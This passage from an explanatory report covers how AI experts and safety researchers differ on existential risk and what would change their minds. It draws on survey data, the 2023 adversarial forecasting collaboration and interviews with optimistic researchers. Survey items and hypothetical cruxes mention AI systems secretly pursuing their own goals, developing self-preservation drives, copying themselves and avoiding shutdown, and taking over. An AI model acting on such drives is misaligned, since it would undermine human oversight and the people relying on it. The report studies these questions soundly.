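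The organizers didn't ask attendees to explain the connection. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 may think alignment research needs a rapid increase in funding to mature in time, while someone who expects it in 2040 may think the research can grow at its present pace and that the danger of people using AI to seize power is more urgent. People who are already alarmed about misalignment may also expect AGI sooner because they pay more attention to evidence that it is near.

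The link between earlier dates and higher estimates of existential risk is less certain. The correlation among the 59 people was −0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to just above zero, so we can't rule out a correlation of zero among people like these.

### Safety researchers and other AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

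| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
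| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' column probably represents seven people, because every average in it is a multiple of one seventh. For example, 1.86 is 13 ÷ 7 and 4.29 is 30 ÷ 7. By the same reasoning, the industry column represents about 14 people. Field gives the safety researchers' share as 9.3%, which would be eight people if 86 answered the question about their careers, or about ten if all 111 did. The published career shares fit a total of 86 much better.

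With only seven safety researchers, differences of less than about one point between them and the academics could easily be chance. Five of the nine differences are at least that large. The two largest are on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. The seven safety researchers' ratings of the second statement add up to only nine, so none of them can have agreed with it.

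The groups were much closer on whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Academics and industry experts leaned slightly toward agreeing that they will, as the safety researchers did. So the groups seem to disagree more about whether people could turn off an AI that resists than about whether AIs will resist. Industry experts rejected the idea that safety work wastes time about as firmly as the safety researchers did.

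Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. They had probably read much of the same material and discussed it with each other. Their average answers may fairly summarize the views of a few people in that program, but they are weak evidence of what alignment researchers in general think.

Field also compared experts by how well they knew AI safety concepts. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field took results like this to suggest that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But worried people have more reason to read about safety, and the link between familiarity and opinion was often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar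 subgoals such as staying switched on, explained only about 5% of the variation in whether experts thought the risks were overstated.

#### The Delphi study

The larger 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues reports ratings only for its whole panel, so they can't be compared by type of employer. Of its 272 experts, 227 gave the type of organization they worked for, including 102 at universities, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies. The study's results by "sector" concern which industries AI is most likely to harm, not where the experts worked.

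Splitting the panel by employer wouldn't reveal much about AI companies. Only the 46% or so of panelists who claimed expertise in AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones could rate the severity of that risk. If company staff claimed this expertise at the same rate, about four of the nine on the panel would have rated it.

The experts who rated it put the chance of catastrophic harm from such systems by 2030 at about 17% if organizations and governments add no new precautions, and 9% if they take cost-effective ones. These figures aren't comparable with the summit's median of 25%, because the Delphi panel considered a much shorter period but used a much lower threshold for harm.

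## What would change their minds?

Few surveys have asked alignment researchers directly what would change their minds. The closest is a 2023 study in which 11 people worried about AI, a mix of safety researchers and well-informed generalists, forecast how they would react to various events. Of the events that could happen by 2030, the most informative to them would have been well-known alignment researchers halving their own estimates of the risk. Other evidence comes from interviews with a few relatively optimistic researchers, from researchers' memories of how their views had changed, and from attempts to persuade AI researchers who mostly did not work on safety.

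### Measuring a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. People can easily say yes when asked whether some discovery would change their minds. It is better to ask them for three probabilities: their current estimate of the chance of catastrophe, the chance that the discovery happens by a certain date, and the chance of catastrophe if it does. These determine the chance of catastrophe if the discovery doesn't happen, because the current estimate must be the weighted average of the two possible later ones.

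Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 25%. They see a 30% chance that testers will catch an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals by 2030, and would then raise their estimate to 50%. If x is their estimate should nothing turn up:

25% = (0.3 × 50%) + (0.7 × x)

x = (25% − 15%) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 14%

So this researcher has to become much less worried if the discovery hasn't been made by 2030. If they would still say 25% then, their estimates are inconsistent, and today's should be 32.5%.

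A shocking event can still be a weak crux if it is very unlikely. If the same researcher gave the discovery only a 1% chance, it would almost certainly not happen, and its absence would lower their estimate only from 25% to about 24.7%.

### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute used questions like these in April and May 2023 to study why informed people disagree about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which had 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics". Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in forecasting contests, and the other two were domain experts. All 11 skeptics had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

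Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

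The larger question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The strict definition covered only extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless might not count.

Over the two months, the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Most of that change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited policymakers' or the public's response to AI risk, which grew after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A fourth participant moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, a fifth had learned more about how often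 other species died out after humans appeared, and the sixth gave no explanation.

Misunderstanding probably isn't the main reason the groups didn't converge, because each could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well afterwards. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in the earlier, larger tournament, where four months of discussion hardly moved specialists or superforecasters, even with incentives to share their best arguments.

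A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the outcome reflected badly on the concerned group. The reader argued that if a long argument about the future can't persuade smart people with a good predictive record, it probably isn't good enough, and that safety researchers have an emotional stake in believing their work is hugely important. That is a reasonable worry, but most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody knows how well the skill carries over to forecasts about 2100. In one early result from the tournament, both groups were too slow, but the experts were closer. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that level in 2025.

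### What would move the concerned group?

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty about catastrophe its answer would remove on average. A question whose answer revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would score 100%. The imaginary researcher's crux above would score about 12%, far more than any question about events before 2030 scored for the median concerned participant.

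| Event by 2030 | Chance of it happening | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.5% |
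| Evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.4% |

Each number is a separate median across the group, so a row doesn't describe any one person and doesn't have to satisfy the formula. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the fourth column from participants' other answers instead of asking for it, so participants may not have realized what their answers implied.

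The five named researchers are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. One participant, whose estimate started at 30%, would have lowered it to 15% if three of them halved theirs, and raised it to about 34% if they didn't. Deferring like this can be sensible, because if people whose reasoning you trust become much less worried, they have probably learned something. But it leaves open what the five would have to learn. In November 2026, Christiano estimated a roughly 10% risk of an AI takeover within a year, so there is little sign that he is about to report a halving.

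The skeptics deferred to their own side too. Their strongest crux was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates at all. On average, the answer to that question would therefore push the two groups further apart, and by more than any other question would.

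The question expected to bring skeptics and concerned participants closest together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%. But skeptics gave it only a 1% chance, so most of the expected convergence comes from concerned participants lowering their estimates slightly if no such finding appears. For a typical pair, learning the answer would remove about one point of a 23-point gap.

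Even the concerned participants disagreed about how to interpret such a finding. Some would worry more, because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, while others would worry less, because the evaluations would have caught the problem in time.

They disagreed more sharply about economic growth. The study's most informative question for the concerned group was whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Six concerned participants would take such growth as a good sign and five as a bad one, so it could change nearly everyone's mind without bringing their views closer together. Growth that fast might mean that people can control very powerful AI, or that very powerful AI has arrived and the danger is near.

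#### Evidence that people already expect

Some popular topics were poor cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate if US growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI models before release. Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence, in which AI models adopt subgoals such as staying switched on, would not have changed it either. The concerned group already thought such demonstrations were 65% likely, and one member said they would not be very difficult to produce, so the group's estimates had largely allowed for them.

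When Rosenberg and colleagues looked only at each participant's best question, the median score rose to about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the skeptics. These figures are probably too high, because picking the best of more than 30 quick guesses tends to select those in which the participant happened to overstate their reaction.

The low scores may also reflect a disagreement that events before 2030 can't settle. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Yet the groups gave similar probabilities (40% and 30%) that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. A skeptic who expects the danger centuries from now has little reason to be reassured or alarmed by what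 happens this decade.

### Five optimists and their reasons

In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be safe: Christiano, Shah, the alignment researcher Adam Gleave, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, found that much of their optimism came from expecting AI to improve gradually, which would let people fix problems as they appeared.

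According to *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah saw a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. This was optimistic for someone in AI safety, but nine of 43 respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey also put the risk from misaligned AI at 10% or less.

Shah's main reason was that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they could cause extinction, and that developers would learn from those failures instead of patching over them. This depends on gradual progress, and he called the speed of change "definitely a crux". He could imagine systems going from twice human ability to three times and then four, but he "would also be pretty worried" if someone suddenly deployed a system with 10,000 times human ability.

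His other crux was whether AI developers would deal with problems properly when they arose. He thought historical case studies of how people had handled new technologies and research on how AI researchers respond to problems could each change his mind.

Christiano also wanted to know how well the relevant institutions solve comparable problems. He thought the most important question dividing optimists and pessimists was whether people in machine learning are right to commonly assume that things will probably work out if they try many approaches and fix what goes wrong. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports that he disagreed with MIRI's researchers because he thought there was not yet good evidence for confident pessimism, so most people's lack of worry did not mean they would stay unworried as human-level AI approached.

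Gleave saw no particular reason to expect sudden jumps, and thought that companies would have to solve some safety problems to make useful products. But he had less confidence in the research community than Shah did. He thought it was almost obsessed with "flashy results" and paid too little attention to reliability, and he did not expect it to solve all the safety problems as early as he would like.

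Hanson was skeptical of the case for working on the problem so early. Hanson thought the original argument assumed that AI would advance so fast and in such a concentrated way that nobody could do much once it started. Many people had since moved away from that scenario, but Hanson hadn't heard many new reasons for starting early. A good argument for starting early that holds even if progress is gradual might therefore change Hanson's mind.

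Bergal's impression was that MIRI's researchers disagreed with the optimists on both main points. They expected human-level AI to arrive fast, and possibly suddenly, and thought people would have incentives to patch a faulty system and put it back into use. Because neither point is mainly about how alignment methods work, economists and sociologists may be better placed than alignment researchers to judge them. Some of the evidence that could change researchers' minds would therefore have to come from outside the field.

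The interviewees also felt they did not understand the other side. Shah said hearing MIRI's reasons would probably change his view, but added that it might not, because he disagreed with MIRI about so much. Gleave was bothered that he didn't know why others had reached different conclusions. The 2023 study suggests that better explanations would have helped the interviewees understand MIRI but might not have changed their estimates much.

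Shah seems to have kept his basic view. As head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically bad goals by default. Christiano was "relatively hopeful" in 2019, which is compatible with seeing a sizable risk, so his more alarming estimates in 2026 don't show how much his view has changed.

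### What researchers remember changing their minds about

Of the main surveys, only the 2020 scenario survey is known to have asked respondents how their views had changed. Of the safety and governance researchers it surveyed, 69% thought the classic scenario, a rapid takeover by one AI system, was less likely than they had when they joined the field.

This doesn't mean that 69% had become less worried about AI. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke and colleagues caution that respondents may have come to expect a different catastrophe to happen first. Suppose someone entered the field in 2015 believing there was a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, including 8 percentage points for a rapid takeover by one system. By 2020, they have read about influence-seeking AIs and AI-driven wars, and they still put the total risk at 10% but assign only 3 points to a rapid takeover. Their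 estimate for that scenario has fallen by more than half, even though they are as worried about AI as before and may still find the scenario's premises plausible.

Still, the figure is a sign that many researchers revise their views. Almost all the alternative scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, mostly through blog posts. If reading about them caused the revisions, written arguments changed researchers' minds about *how* AI might cause a catastrophe, though possibly not about how likely one is.

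The respondents were also relying on memory. Someone who now finds the classic scenario far-fetched may exaggerate how strongly they once believed in it, or forget that they ever did. And the survey reached only people who were still in the field, so it missed anyone who had stopped believing in AI risk altogether and taken another job.

### Trying to persuade AI researchers

Severin Field's 2025 belief survey, which reached few safety researchers, included an experiment. Respondents rated its nine statements, read a short passage and then rated the statements again. Field randomly assigned each person one of four texts:

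- an essay on the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- an older warning about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the baseline

The baseline is useful because people may change their answers simply from being asked twice. If readers of Russell's essay changed their answers no more than readers of the *Wired* article did, the essay's arguments probably didn't cause the change.

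Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. No text clearly worked better than another, though respondents found Russell's essay the most convincing. One complained that a passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The experiment was too small to show that the experts' worldviews are hard to shift, though Field may be right to suggest that they are. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, the difference between two texts would have a margin of error of about half a point, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is not much time to change a view someone has held for years.

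Longer conversations may do more to change researchers' minds. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to leading conferences. Gates asked for their reactions to the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have reasons to avoid being switched off. The researchers were divided on both. Common objections were that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work or catch them in testing.

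Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. About 95% of interviewees responded to the follow-up, so the missing responses can't have changed these figures much.

Gates asked 58 interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said they had. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have done so. If none of the other 39 interviewees had changed their minds, the share would be about 25%.

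Some of the researchers who did not want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples of alignment problems in existing systems. The skeptics in the 2023 study also gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory. The concerned group was more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps, so a worried alignment researcher might learn nothing new from an experiment that persuades a doubtful machine learning researcher.

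### How far to trust self-reported change

"A lasting effect on my beliefs" can mean very different things. One interviewee might have gone from dismissing AI risk to worrying about it, while another might have remembered a new term or become more confident that the arguments were wrong. People who enjoyed talking to Gates may also have wanted to give an encouraging answer. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many of these researchers would have changed their views over those months anyway.

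People can also find it hard to say whether they changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had worked on joint studies with their intellectual opponents. When asked whether either side had shifted its beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and about 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that each theory had "evolved a bit".

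Greg Kestin and Nate Soares asked people the same question before and after the Harvard event in March 2026, so the results don't rely on memory. At the event, Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superhuman AI threatens everyone's survival. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

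Ten people are too few to show that experts move in the opposite direction from everyone else. But the experts had probably heard most of the arguments before, which would explain why they moved less. Alignment researchers are in the same position, so another good talk is unlikely to change their minds much. Jan Leike grew more optimistic during 2025, mainly because of new measurements of how models behave.

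Before-and-after surveys also have weaknesses. The Harvard audience chose from seven ranges, so someone who went from 61% to 79% would appear not to have changed. People who have just heard a persuasive speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

Crux questions depend on self-knowledge too, because people have to predict their own reactions. A researcher may sincerely expect to lower their estimate from 25% to 14% if no alarming discovery appears by 2030, then find reasons to keep it at 25%. Most questions in the 2023 study resolve by the end of 2030, and the organizers could then check this by asking the same 22 people for new estimates and comparing those with the changes they predicted.
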